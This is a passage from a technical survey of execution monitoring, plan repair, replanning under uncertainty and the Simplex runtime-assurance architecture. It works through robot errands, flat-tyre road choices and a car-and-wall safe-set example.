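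Their example is a buyer choosing between two markets. Suppose the round trip to market 1 costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while the trip to market 2 costs 20 and each item costs 3. For four items, market 1 is cheaper, at 30 against 32. If the order grows to six, market 2 is cheaper, at 38 against 40. The original plan would still deliver all six items, so a monitor that checked only for failure would not react. If a market appears in none of the formulas, the monitor doesn't need to recalculate anything when prices there change.

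Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on nine shopping problems of this kind, changing one fact at a time to produce 2,574 cases. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found that it no longer worked in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, but in 340 of these, about half, the new plan was no better than the old one. These needless alarms occur because an estimate that is too optimistic can make an alternative look better than it is. Checking was still 209 times faster than replanning on average, and slower in only eight cases.

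The method needs a planner that finds the best plan. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, consider this unrealistic for many robots and look for a simpler kind of improvement. Their monitor watches for facts that the plan was going to bring about later. If one becomes true early, some of the remaining actions may be unnecessary.

In one example, a robot has to collect one object from room L1 and another from room L2, and it must prepare each object before grasping it. After the robot arrives in L1, someone hands it the object from L2. The monitor has a record of which action produces each fact and which action needs it. Nothing now needs the second grasp, so the monitor removes it. The second preparation then becomes unnecessary, and so does the trip to L2. The monitor removes both, leaving two actions. PLANEX could skip to a later point in a plan,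 but it could not remove steps from the end. SIPE could remove unnecessary steps, but it considered only one candidate section at a time and kept that section if removing it caused a problem elsewhere.

In simulations of three simple tasks, Borrajo and Veloso compared their monitor with a system that replanned whenever the observed state differed from the expected one. Replanning took up to a hundred times as much computation but produced slightly shorter plans. In the largest room problem, with a 10% chance of an opportunity at each step, the robot carried out 110 actions with the monitor and 103 with constant replanning. The comparison favours the monitor, because the simulated robot noticed five new objects, people or ingredients after every action, and the other system replanned each time. A monitor that used regression to ignore irrelevant changes would have been a stronger baseline.

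### Alerts for people

When a person supervises the machines, the monitor must also select the facts worth that person's attention. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of the alarms were false. They built monitors for army units and small teams of robots, and they distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps someone make a decision. An alert also interrupts them, so it may not be worthwhile if they are busy with something more urgent. But it can be worth reminding someone of a fact they learned hours ago if they are about to make a decision that depends on it.

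The army monitor estimated these values with rules that users could adjust. By default, it reported a delay only after 30 seconds and a unit's position only if it was off by more than 150 metres. It did not repeat an alert about the same enemy activity for 90 seconds unless the threat had become significantly closer or stronger. After 12 minutes, an earlier alert no longer prevented a new one, because the user might have forgotten the earlier one.

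Wilkins and colleagues tested the system on a detailed simulation of a 90-minute battle, which generated more than 45,000 events. The battalion commander's monitor issued 73 alerts. The developers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the system's alerts should not have appeared and that the system had missed nothing important. This is much better than the hospital figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the hospital study counted false alarms in real use, while Wilkins and colleagues counted alerts of little value in a simulation and helped judge them.

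### When is a check worth its cost?

Boutilier gives a mathematical answer to the choice between the two extremes. A check has value only if its result could change what the robot does. If the check is perfectly accurate, its expected value is

probability that the precondition has failed × (value of the best plan if the robot knows − value of the outcome if it doesn't).

The check is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost.

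In the three-action plan, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone locked door B before the errand began. If the robot learns this in room 1, its best alternative plan is worth 9. If it learns in room 2, the best alternative is worth 8. If it tries to push the box through the locked door, the outcome is worth only 3. A check from room 1 therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × (9 − 3) = 0.6, and a check from room 2 has an expected value of 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5. Suppose checking reduces the plan's value by 0.4 in room 1, because the robot has to ask somebody, and by 0.2 in room 2. The check from room 1 has a net gain of 0.2, so it would be worth making if it were the only one available, but the robot does better to wait until room 2, where the net gain is 0.3. Whether the robot should check at a given point therefore depends on what it could check later.

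Sensor errors can make a fact not worth monitoring. Suppose the robot's camera reports "locked" for 90% of locked doors but also for 20% of unlocked ones. After a "locked" report, the probability that door B is locked rises from 10% to only about 33%. If the complete errand is worth 20, carrying on is still worth about 14 on average, compared with 8 for the alternative plan. The robot should carry on whatever the camera reports, so there is no point in using the camera.

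Boutilier's full model needs four kinds of information:

- how likely each precondition is to fail, or to become true again by itself;
- the cost of attempting an action whose precondition is false;
- the value of the best alternative plan at each step;
- the cost and accuracy of each check.

At every step, the robot first chooses which preconditions to check and then decides whether to continue or switch to the alternative plan. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when the true state is uncertain. The problem quickly becomes too large to solve, because n preconditions give 2ⁿ possible states and 2ⁿ possible sets of checks, and a single set of checks can have up to 2ⁿ outcomes.

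Boutilier therefore solves a separate small problem for each precondition, as if it were the only one that could fail. During execution, the robot makes a check or abandons the plan whenever any of these solutions prescribes it. This can make the robot too persistent, because several individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If five independent preconditions each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one will fail is 41%. A second version corrects for this by working back from the last step and using the later risks to reduce the estimated value of continuing the plan.

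On a three-step plan, the exact solution took 9,608 seconds to compute and the approximation took about 6. The approximate decisions were on average within 5% of the best possible value. At worst, they lost 17% in the simpler version and 14% in the corrected one. When the robot was at least 90% sure of every precondition, all its decisions were optimal. On a 400-step plan, the approximation took about four hours.

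The accuracy figures come from that single three-step plan, which Boutilier chose because it was easy to solve exactly. On another three-step plan, the exact method had not finished after 21 hours, so nobody could measure how much value the approximation lost on the long plans it was meant for. The model also assumes that preconditions fail independently, which is wrong if one caretaker locks every door in the building. Its inputs are hard to get, since few designers know how often a particular door will be locked.

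### Plans that make failures visible

Boutilier's robot can choose to check any precondition, but other robots often have no sensor reading that would reveal whether an assumption has failed. Suppose the box in the three-action plan can slip off the push bar without the robot detecting it by touch, and the robot's camera faces away from the box. If the box slips off in room 2, the robot will still go to room 3, plug in and report success.

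Assumption-based planning, as Alexandre Albore and Piergiorgio Bertoli developed it in the mid-2000s, deals with this problem before execution. The designer states assumptions about how the world will normally behave, such as "the box stays on the bar". The planner then looks for a plan that works if they are true, which is much easier than preparing for everything that could happen. But it accepts a plan only if the robot's observations during execution would reveal any false assumption that endangered the goal. The planner would reject the original plan for the box, but it could accept one in which the robot turns round to look for the box before plugging in.

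The plan does not have to reveal a false assumption if the errand still succeeds, as it does when the box slips off and the robot's bar catches it again. The method depends on the designer's model of what the sensors can detect, and it covers only the assumptions the designer has stated. For those assumptions, the choice of actions determines what the monitor can detect.

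## When is replanning enough?

When a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, the robot can repair its plan or replan. On Shakey, PLANEX could do something in between by asking STRIPS for a short plan that led back into the old one. Repair and replanning both happen after the failure, so neither can help a robot that is already in a dead end.

### Repairing the plan or starting again

In the worst case, repairing a plan is no easier than planning from scratch, even though the planner has already done much of the work. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved this for STRIPS-style actions in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*. The result holds even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact.

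Nobody knows a quick method for planning in general, so nobody should expect one for modifying plans, even when the goal gains only one fact. A program that could always make such a modification quickly could also solve any planning problem quickly. It would start with an empty goal, which the empty plan achieves, and add the facts of the real goal one at a time, adapting the plan after each. A goal with ten facts would take ten quick modifications.

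Trying to keep as many of the old steps as possible can make the problem even harder. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that a program can solve quickly from scratch, but whose most conservative repair is NP-complete, meaning that no known method avoids a steep rise in computing time as the problems grow. A planner that starts again can accept any plan that works, while a conservative one has to find the working plan that keeps the most old steps. It can't first decide which steps to keep and then fill the gaps, because finding the largest reusable part of a plan is in general as hard as planning.

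These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler stress that repair may still save time in some situations. They also distinguish two reasons for repairing a plan: to save computation and to disturb existing arrangements as little as possible. If a colleague has already reserved a lift for the robot, a conservative repair may be worth the extra computing time. They also warn that searching a library for a suitable old plan can take more time than reuse saves, but a robot in the middle of an errand doesn't need this search because it already has the plan to be repaired.

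Repair has done better in experiments. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning with a version of the planner LPG that adapted the existing plan. Repair was faster and produced plans more like the old ones, a property called stability. The paper measures stability by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans.

The robot has to go to room 2, push a box to room 3 and plug itself in. If door A is shut but not locked, a repair can add "open door A" at the start and keep the three original actions, which gives a difference of 1. A planner that starts again might send the robot to room 2 through room 4. That plan loses one old action and gains two new ones, a difference of 3. Both plans reach the goal, but people who expected the robot at door A would have to adjust to the second one. The measure ignores order, so two plans with the same actions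 in a different order have a difference of 0.

The 2006 experiments covered only changes that happened before the robot began to act. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) extended the LPG program to handle failures during execution and compared it with the researchers' own repair program, SHOPFixer. Tests on more than 700 problems from three standard planning domains confirmed that repair generally took less computation than replanning and changed the plan less. The researchers measured similarity by how well a compression program could shorten the original and new plans together, which gives some credit to actions that are similar but not identical.

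The speed advantage of repair over replanning depends on when the failure happens and how large it is. *Dynamic Repairing A* compares a repair algorithm with A* search from scratch. Repair was 10–80% faster in most cases, provided that the robot had completed less than about 40–50% of the plan and the changes were small or moderate. Repair helps less near the end of a plan, probably because little is left to reuse and a new plan from the current state is short anyway.

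### How a repair grows into a new plan

A system can start with a small repair and widen the search if that fails, so it doesn't have to choose between repair and replanning in advance. Hierarchical planners are well suited to this because they build a plan by breaking large tasks into smaller ones until only actions remain (Georgievski and Aiello, *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, 2014). This produces a tree that records which actions serve which task.

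When an expected effect failed to appear, O-Plan2, a hierarchical planner from 1989, first checked whether any later step needed it. If so, it looked for extra steps that would restore the effect. SIADEX, from 2005, planned operations against forest fires, where a completely new plan can mean recalling crews and aircraft already on their way.

SHOPFixer shows how the search can widen. Suppose the task "deliver the box" consists of "reach the box" and "bring it to room 3", and the robot can reach the box through either door A or room 4. The plan uses door A, but someone locks that door before the robot sets off.

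SHOPFixer records which facts each task needs and which earlier action, if any, made them true. It looks up "door A is open" and finds the first task that depends on it, going through the door. It then moves up one level, to "reach the box", and resumes planning there. The route through room 4 works, so the planner doesn't have to reconsider the whole errand. If both routes were blocked, it would move up again, to "deliver the box", and look for another way to do that. If the search reaches the top of the tree, the planner replans everything except what the robot has already done.

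If no task depends on the changed fact, SHOPFixer leaves the plan alone. But it sometimes reopens part of a plan unnecessarily. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a task that requires any employee to be at any monitoring station. The program may record only one such employee and treat the task as broken when that person leaves. Goldman and colleagues accept this because an exact check could be very slow, and the savings from repair were still substantial in their experiments.

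Hierarchical planners also depend heavily on the people who write the task descriptions. If nobody has described the route through room 4 as a way to reach the box, the planner may miss that route. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) finds that three recent algorithms use three different definitions of the problem, so they differ in which failures they can repair.

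### Planning for the favourable case

Repair and replanning deal with surprises after they happen. A planner could instead consider them beforehand. If a push moves the box 80% of the time, drops it 15% of the time and jams the door 5% of the time, the planner could prepare a response to each outcome. But the number of cases grows quickly with the length of the plan. It takes less computation to plan as if the favourable outcome will happen, and replan if it doesn't.

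FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) removes the probabilities from the problem and passes the simplified version to FF, a fast planner for actions with certain outcomes. FF-Replan follows FF's plan until the state differs from the expected one, then calls FF again from the new state.

The program has two versions, which simplify the problem differently. The first keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, so the push always moves the box. The second turns each possible outcome into a separate action. The push becomes three actions, one that moves the box, one that drops it and one that jams the door, and the planner picks whichever suits its plan.

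The first version of FF-Replan won the probabilistic track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. It ignored the probabilities, which most of the other entries used. A server simulated the world by sending each planner the current state, receiving an action and replying with the next state. The planners had 15 minutes to attempt each problem 30 times.

Nobody entered FF-Replan in the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues later ran its second version on the competition's problems. It did better overall than the official winner, with the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and the second highest in the other four.

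FF-Replan did best where failed actions only caused delays. In the 2004 problems about stacking blocks and delivering boxes, the robot could try again when an action failed. FF-Replan beat all the entries that did not use advice written by people, and was only slightly worse on two problems than those that did. Speed mattered more than foresight because many planners that reasoned about probabilities could not handle large problems.

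Planning only on each action's most likely outcome can make a solvable problem look impossible. In a 2004 travel problem, the version that did this failed every time because its simplified problem had no solution. The version that could also plan on less likely outcomes succeeded every time, but it can produce strange plans. For example, a robot picking up a block sometimes drops it on the table. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, so the planner can save one by planning to drop it.

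The second version does have a weak guarantee. It chooses an action only if that action begins some plan with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. But it doesn't distinguish a 99% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

Even without dead ends, ignoring the probabilities can be wasteful. Jiménez, Coles and Smith point out that in some domains the resulting plans are so fragile that the program has to replan too often. FF-Replan also started each new plan from scratch. Yoon and colleagues attributed its second place in two of the 2006 domains mainly to the time FF needed on the larger problems.

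Both versions did badly on 2004 problems with dead ends. In one domain, where blocks could explode and ruin things the plan needed, both failed most of their attempts, though the second was the only planner in the comparison that succeeded at all. It had the best success rate on the 2006 problems with exploding blocks, but Yoon and colleagues found that these were significantly easier because avoiding explosions mattered less. In a driving domain with flat tyres, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, but many of the problems needed no careful choice of route, and it seems to have been lucky in the others. So the competition showed that replanning was a strong method for the problems the organisers had chosen, which often gave little advantage to planning for failures in advance.

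### A short road without spare tyres

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, made this objection precise by defining a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, in which a planner that considers the probabilities beforehand can do better than one that replans afterwards. A simplified version of one of their test problems, about a car that can get a flat tyre, shows what goes wrong.

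Two roads lead from a town to the coast. The short road has three legs and the long road has six. Each leg takes 10 minutes, and on each there is a 50% chance that a tyre will burst just before the end. Every stop on the long road, including the last, has a spare tyre, and the driver can walk ahead to fetch it. Replacing the tyre takes 20 minutes. The short road has no spares, and the car can't turn round on it.

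The optimistic planner assumes that no tyre will burst. It compares 30 minutes on the short road with 60 on the long one, and takes the short road. If a tyre bursts, the program tries to replan, but no plan exists. The car arrives only if all three legs go well, and the probability of that is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight. In the one successful case, the program never needs to replan. In the seven others, replanning is useless. A faster planner or a better monitor would make no difference, because the mistake was to take the short road in the first place.

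A planner that accounts for bursts before the car sets off chooses the long road. The car has three bursts on average along the way, so the expected journey time is 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 minutes, but it always arrives. The optimistic choice of the short road would be much easier to defend if bursts were rare. With a 1% chance of a burst on each leg, the car would get through about 97% of the time.

The choice also depends on what being stranded costs. Suppose a breakdown truck can take the car to the coast. The car drives for an average of 17.5 minutes on the short road before it arrives or breaks down, and it needs the truck seven times out of eight. If the truck takes D minutes to collect and deliver the car, the average journey is

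17.5 + 0.875 × D minutes.

This is less than 120 if D is below about 117. With a truck that takes an hour and a half, even a planner that knows all the probabilities should choose the short road.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* formalizes this difference. The standard model for reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost assumes that the goal is reachable from every state, which rules out events such as an aircraft crash in a storm. The paper separates problems in which the planner can avoid dead ends from those in which some risk is unavoidable. In the second kind, the designer has to decide whether a dead end carries a finite penalty, like the breakdown truck, or whether the planner should minimize the chance of failure first and cost second.

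Some planners keep most of the speed of replanning but look further ahead. Yoon and colleagues propose moving towards hindsight optimisation, which draws many possible futures at random, plans separately for each and averages the results. The short road would fail in about seven-eighths of these futures, so the planner would choose the long one. The method is still too optimistic in general, because each plan is made for a future whose failures are already known. Robust-FF, which won the 2008 competition, starts with an optimistic plan, works out which states outside the plan the robot is likely to reach, and adds plans for those states until the chance of having to replan is small.

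### When optimism provably works

In the road example, the optimistic planner would eventually succeed if the breakdown truck towed the car back to the town and gave it a new tyre. The planner would still take the short road, with only a one in eight chance of arriving on each attempt, but it could keep trying. It would need eight attempts on average, and would have about a 93% chance of arriving within 20.

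The same reasoning applies to any problem with finitely many states, if the robot can see the state and still has some chance of reaching the goal from wherever it ends up. Suppose that the replanner's current plan always has at most N actions left, and at least a probability p of going as expected. Then the probability that the robot has not reached the goal after k × N actions is at most

(1 − p)ᵏ,

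which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The guarantee may be of little practical use if p is tiny, but the robot will not fail for ever.

Researchers have proved stronger results for robots that cross unknown ground. Such a robot often assumes that any ground it hasn't seen is clear. It plans the shortest route to its destination, follows that route until it finds an obstacle, adds the obstacle to its map and plans again. Sven Koenig, Craig Tovey and Yuri Smirnov analysed this method in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* (2003).

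If a route exists, the robot must arrive. Divide the ground into n cells, some of them blocked. Between surprises, the robot follows a shortest route and never enters a cell twice, so it makes fewer than n moves. Each surprise reveals at least one new blocked cell, and there are fewer than n of those, so the robot arrives in fewer than n² moves. If no route exists, the robot eventually finds enough blocked cells to prove this, and it can stop.

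The worst-case distance actually grows much more slowly than n². Koenig and his colleagues showed that on some maps it grows at least as fast as n log n / log log n. Later work that included Koenig and Tovey proved that on the grids robots normally use, it never grows faster than n log n. A robot that explored systematically, going down each passage and back at most once, would need at most about 2n moves. An optimistic robot can therefore travel farther than a systematic one, but by a factor that grows very slowly. But it often goes almost straight to its destination, because much of the ground is clear.

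The proof assumes that the robot can always go back the way it came. If the map includes a ledge that the robot can drop from but not climb, the shortest route may lead over it into a pit, and the bound no longer holds. The proof also assumes that obstacles stay where they are. If a caretaker kept locking and unlocking doors, the number of surprises would have no limit.

Some facts stay hidden until the robot checks them. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (2011), developed a planner that guesses what each check will reveal and replans if it was wrong. They proved that this method finds its way to the goal under four conditions:

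- every action has a certain effect;
- no effect depends on a fact that was hidden at the start;
- what the robot knew at the start about how the hidden facts are related remains true;
- the robot can get from any state to any other.

Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of three doors is unlocked. It assumes that this is door 1, goes there and finds it locked. It then tries door 2. If that is locked too, it knows without checking that door 3 is unlocked, so it can be wrong at most twice. More generally, the robot learns at least one new fact from every surprise, so the surprises must eventually end.

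The second condition keeps the robot's uncertainty about one fact from making it uncertain about others. Suppose a button opens a door only if a hidden fuse is intact. If the robot presses the button but can't see the door, it is unsure about both the fuse and the door. It might then have to track many combinations of facts, which Bonet and Geffner's method avoids.

In all these results, the robot can recover from its mistakes and can detect them by observation. The short road fails because the car can't recover from a burst tyre. If the box slips off the push bar unnoticed, the robot could easily go back for it, but no observation triggers replanning. More computing power does not solve either problem.

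### What current robots do

According to Wertheim and Brafman, current robots mostly replan because the alternatives have been hard to use. A planner can work out in advance what to do after every possible observation, but this often takes too much computation for a robot that handles many objects. Wertheim and Brafman know of no robot system that uses planners designed for cases where the state is fully visible but the effects of actions are uncertain and their probabilities unknown.

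Some planners use probabilities to choose one action at a time, rather than preparing a complete set of responses. They consider several possible futures and how likely each one is. This works on larger problems, and a robot can stop the calculation whenever it has to act, although the choice may be poor if it stops too soon. Unlike a simple replanner, these planners can judge whether the robot should look at a door before setting off.

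The guarantees above ignore the time and energy that replanning takes. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning* (Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux) discusses a planetary rover with limited power and a fixed time window for one of its measurements. Its wheels may slip, or it may lose track of the rock it is driving towards. The paper lists processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as the problems of replanning. If the rover uses up its time window driving to a rock it cannot reach, a new plan can't recover the lost time, even if the rover is undamaged.

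*GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at JPMorganChase that applies the same approach to office work. A language model translates a request into a planning problem, a conventional planner finds the actions, and the system replans if one of them fails. Its tasks include reading data files, making charts and sending emails. If the system can't read a file, little is lost and it can try something else. But no later plan can undo sending a confidential chart to the wrong client, and the system may not detect an error, since the email went out as instructed.

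Designers can therefore treat actions in the same plan differently. For actions that the machine can reverse and whose failures it can detect, optimistic planning with replanning is usually enough. Before an irreversible action, the planner should account for what happens if its assumptions are wrong, and it may be worth checking them even when the check takes a lot of time or resources.

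## How does the Simplex architecture keep an untrusted controller safe?

An irreversible action is less risky if a trusted component can inspect the result first. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha illustrates this with a program that has to sort a list. Correct order is critical, while speed is only desirable. Engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but they also have a faster, more complicated program that they can't verify.

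The system runs the fast program in its own virtual machine. The program can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them. Without this restriction, a faulty program could return 1, 2, 3 for any input and the answer would still be in order. The verified component then checks the order in one pass. For 1,000 items this takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can need almost 500,000. If the order is wrong, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the system uses bubble sort instead.

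The answer is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that the proof would still hold if a person did the sorting. The worst case is slower, because the system may wait for the whole time limit before bubble sort starts.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's own, presents the example as an exam. Joe gets an A for a correct fast program, a B for a correct slow one and an F for an incorrect one. He knows bubble sort but has only a 50% chance of getting the fast method right. Submitting the fast method alone would get him an A or an F, but if he adds the check and the bubble sort, he gets an A or a B.

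### Why a command is harder to check than a list

If the fast sorter fails, bubble sort can start again from the original list, but a controller cannot undo a command. After half a second of unwanted acceleration, the backup controller has to take over a vehicle that is in a different place and moving faster. Momentum will carry the vehicle further even if the next command is perfect.

It is also hard to define a correct command. The best throttle setting may depend on fuel, comfort and the rest of the journey, and a component that could work this out would be as complicated as the controller it was checking. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe starting from that state, the system allows the command, even if it looks strange. Otherwise, the system rejects it.

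The untrusted controller can be a person or a piece of software. Sha's example of a person is a patient using a pump to take morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump must be safe however often the patient presses the button. In the Boeing 777, the untrusted controller is the normal flight controller, which is new and complex. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

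### Upgrades without stopping the factory

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade software safely while a system was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The improvement had been demonstrated in a pilot plant and needed only minor changes to the control software. But the technician who wrote that software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, so the factory never adopted the improvement.

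The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the program has a design error, because every copy has the same error. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, but if engineers upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

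Simplex uses analytic redundancy, in which two components can produce different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements. For example, an aircraft's oxygen masks and its pressurised cabin work differently, but both keep the passengers alive. Similarly, an old controller can back up a new one even if they would steer the machine differently.

The researchers demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the architecture to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

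### One simple backup or several independent versions?

Another way to guard against design errors is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the system uses the majority's answer. Sha argued against it in a 2001 article, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises in slides. The argument starts from three postulates: complexity causes bugs, the last bugs are harder to remove than the first, and every budget is limited. A formula that satisfies the first two gives the probability that a program runs for time t without failing as

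R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant.

Suppose kCt is 1 and the budget is 10 units of effort. If one team gets the whole budget, its program is 90% reliable. If three teams share it equally, each program is only 74% reliable. Even if their faults are independent, a majority of the three is right only 83% of the time. A simple backup with a tenth of the complexity and half the budget is 98% reliable.

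These figures illustrate the trade-off, but they come from an assumed formula rather than a measured one. Under the same formula, three independent versions would do better than one if a single team could use the whole budget to make a program more than about 96% reliable.

A stronger objection is that the versions may not fail independently. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) notes that even a small chance of shared faults removes much of the benefit. If each of three versions fails 1% of the time and the faults are independent, a majority fails about 0.03% of the time. If one failure in ten comes from a mistake that all three teams made, that figure quadruples to about 0.12%. Foo adds that there is no method to ensure that the faults are independent.

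*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Developers focus on making the safe algorithm simple enough to verify, and do not need to build two equally capable programs with unrelated faults.

### What each part has to do

A machine's state includes its position, its speed and anything else that the physics and the safety rules depend on. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write each safety rule as a quantity that must never fall below zero. For example, if a pilot has to stay at least 30 metres from another aircraft, the quantity is the distance in metres minus 30. The constraint set contains every state in which all these quantities are zero or more.

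The safe set contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within the rules indefinitely, so it depends on what that controller can do. A backup that can only brake has a smaller safe set than one that can also steer.

The decision module chooses between the primary's command and the backup's in every control cycle. In the version that Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe, the order is as follows:

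1. The backup controller computes a command and places it in the output buffer, ready for the motors.
2. The primary controller computes its own command.
3. The decision module works out whether the machine would still be safe after the primary's command. If so, that command replaces the one in the buffer.

With this order, the backup's command is the default, so a safe command is already in place if the primary controller hangs or computes its command too late.

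### The safety argument

Let S be the safe set, and let xₖ be the state at decision k. The model predicts that if the machine carries out command u, its state at the next decision will be F(xₖ, u). The argument is an induction over the decisions:

- At the start, x₀ is in S.
- Suppose xₖ is in S. If F(xₖ, u) is in S for the primary's command u, the module allows the command, and xₖ₊₁ is in S.
- If F(xₖ, u) is not in S, the backup acts instead. The backup never takes the machine out of S, so xₖ₊₁ is again in S.

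The machine is therefore in S at every decision, and every state in S obeys the safety rules. The argument for Shakey's kernels had a similar form, but it held only if each action in the plan had the effects in its description. The Simplex argument holds however bad the primary's commands are. The primary can be a neural network or a program full of bugs, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise designers to have some confidence in the primary controller and to treat runtime assurance as an addition to it.

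The proof does depend on several other things:

- The machine starts in the safe set.
- The safety rules cover the harm that matters. A car that brakes hard to avoid a wall may cause a collision with the lorry behind it if the rules mention only the wall.
- The backup controller really does keep the machine in S, and its program has no bugs.
- The sensors report the state accurately enough.
- The model predicts the next state accurately enough.
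- The backup controller and the decision module run on time in every cycle, and their commands reach the motors.
- The machine breaks no rule between two decisions.

Some of these premises concern the physical world, so no proof about the software can establish them. Crenshaw worked on a set of model cars that sometimes collided, and found flaws in the vision system that located them. After a redesign based on Simplex, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time in trials. It also reported its confidence in each location, so that a car could stop when its position was uncertain. The model can also fail. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds to commands, after which the original Simplex design may no longer work.

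### A car and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the safe set with a car driving straight at a wall. Let x be the car's position in metres, with the wall at 0, so x = −8 means 8 metres before the wall. Let v be its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The car can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

The constraint set contains every state in which x is at most 0. To stop from speed v, the car needs v²/2 metres, so it can stop in time if v²/2 is no more than −x. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the condition for the safe set:

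h = −2x − v² ≥ 0.

At 8 metres from the wall, for example, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. During full braking, h stays constant because 2x and v² fall by equal amounts. Once the car stops, v is 0, so the remaining gap is h/2 metres.

Suppose that the decision module acts every 0.5 seconds. The car is at x = −8, and the primary controller requests full acceleration. The result depends on the car's speed:

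| Speed now | h now | After 0.5 s of full acceleration | h then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | x = −6.375, v = 3.5 | 0.5 | Allow the command |
| 3.2 | 5.76 | x = −6.275, v = 3.7 | −1.14 | Switch to the backup |

In the first case, the backup could take over at the next decision and stop the car 25 centimetres from the wall. In the second, the car would need 6.845 metres to stop but have only 6.275, so it would hit the wall at about 1.1 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

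The module must therefore switch to the backup now, although the car is still safe. If it does, the car stops 2.88 metres from the wall. A module that checked only the current state would compute h = 5.76 and allow the acceleration, and by the next decision the backup could no longer stop the car before the wall.

The result also depends on the command. If the primary had commanded a constant speed of 3.2, h would have been 2.56 after half a second and the module would have allowed it. More frequent decisions also help. Full acceleration for T seconds lowers h by 4vT + 2T², so with decisions every 0.1 seconds, the interval Hobbs and colleagues use in their simulations, h would fall only from 5.76 to 4.46. The module could then let the car accelerate and check again.

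In this example, the machine doesn't break any rules between decisions. While the car accelerates towards the wall, h only falls, so if it is at least 0 at the end of the interval, it was at least 0 throughout. For more complicated machines, checking only at separate moments can miss a brief violation, so designers have to use shorter intervals or leave a margin.

### How engineers find the safe set

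The car's safe set follows from the formula for stopping distance. Most machines have more variables and no such formula, so engineers look for a smaller set that they can prove safe.

One way to find a safe set is to use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the point where the machine should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls while the backup controller is acting. The backup therefore can never move the machine to a state with a higher number. If every state with a number of at most 1 satisfies the safety rules, those states form a safe set.

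In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, the backup controller makes the machine behave like a weight on a spring with a damper. Its position p and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square. The Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v².

While the backup acts, V changes at a rate of −0.2p² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at the resting point. The states where V is at most 1 form an ellipse inside the square.

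This ellipse covers about 69% of the square, and some of the states it leaves out are safe. For example, if the weight is at rest at p = 0.95, the spring pulls it back towards the centre and it never breaks a rule. But V is 1.083 there, so the state is outside the ellipse, and a decision module that used the ellipse would not let the primary controller move the weight to that point.

A suitable Lyapunov function is difficult to find by hand, but a computer can find one if the machine's behaviour is approximately linear. The backup's command is then u = Kx, a weighted sum of the state variables, and the Lyapunov function is xᵀPx, where the matrix P sets the size and shape of an ellipsoid. The function must decrease while the backup acts, and the ellipsoid must stay within the safety rules and the limits of the motors. Engineers write these requirements as linear matrix inequalities, which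 standard optimisation programs can handle efficiently, and the program finds the largest ellipsoid that meets them. Abdi and colleagues explain that this produces K and P together, giving engineers both a backup controller and its safe set. They report that designers have used the method for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16 fighter.

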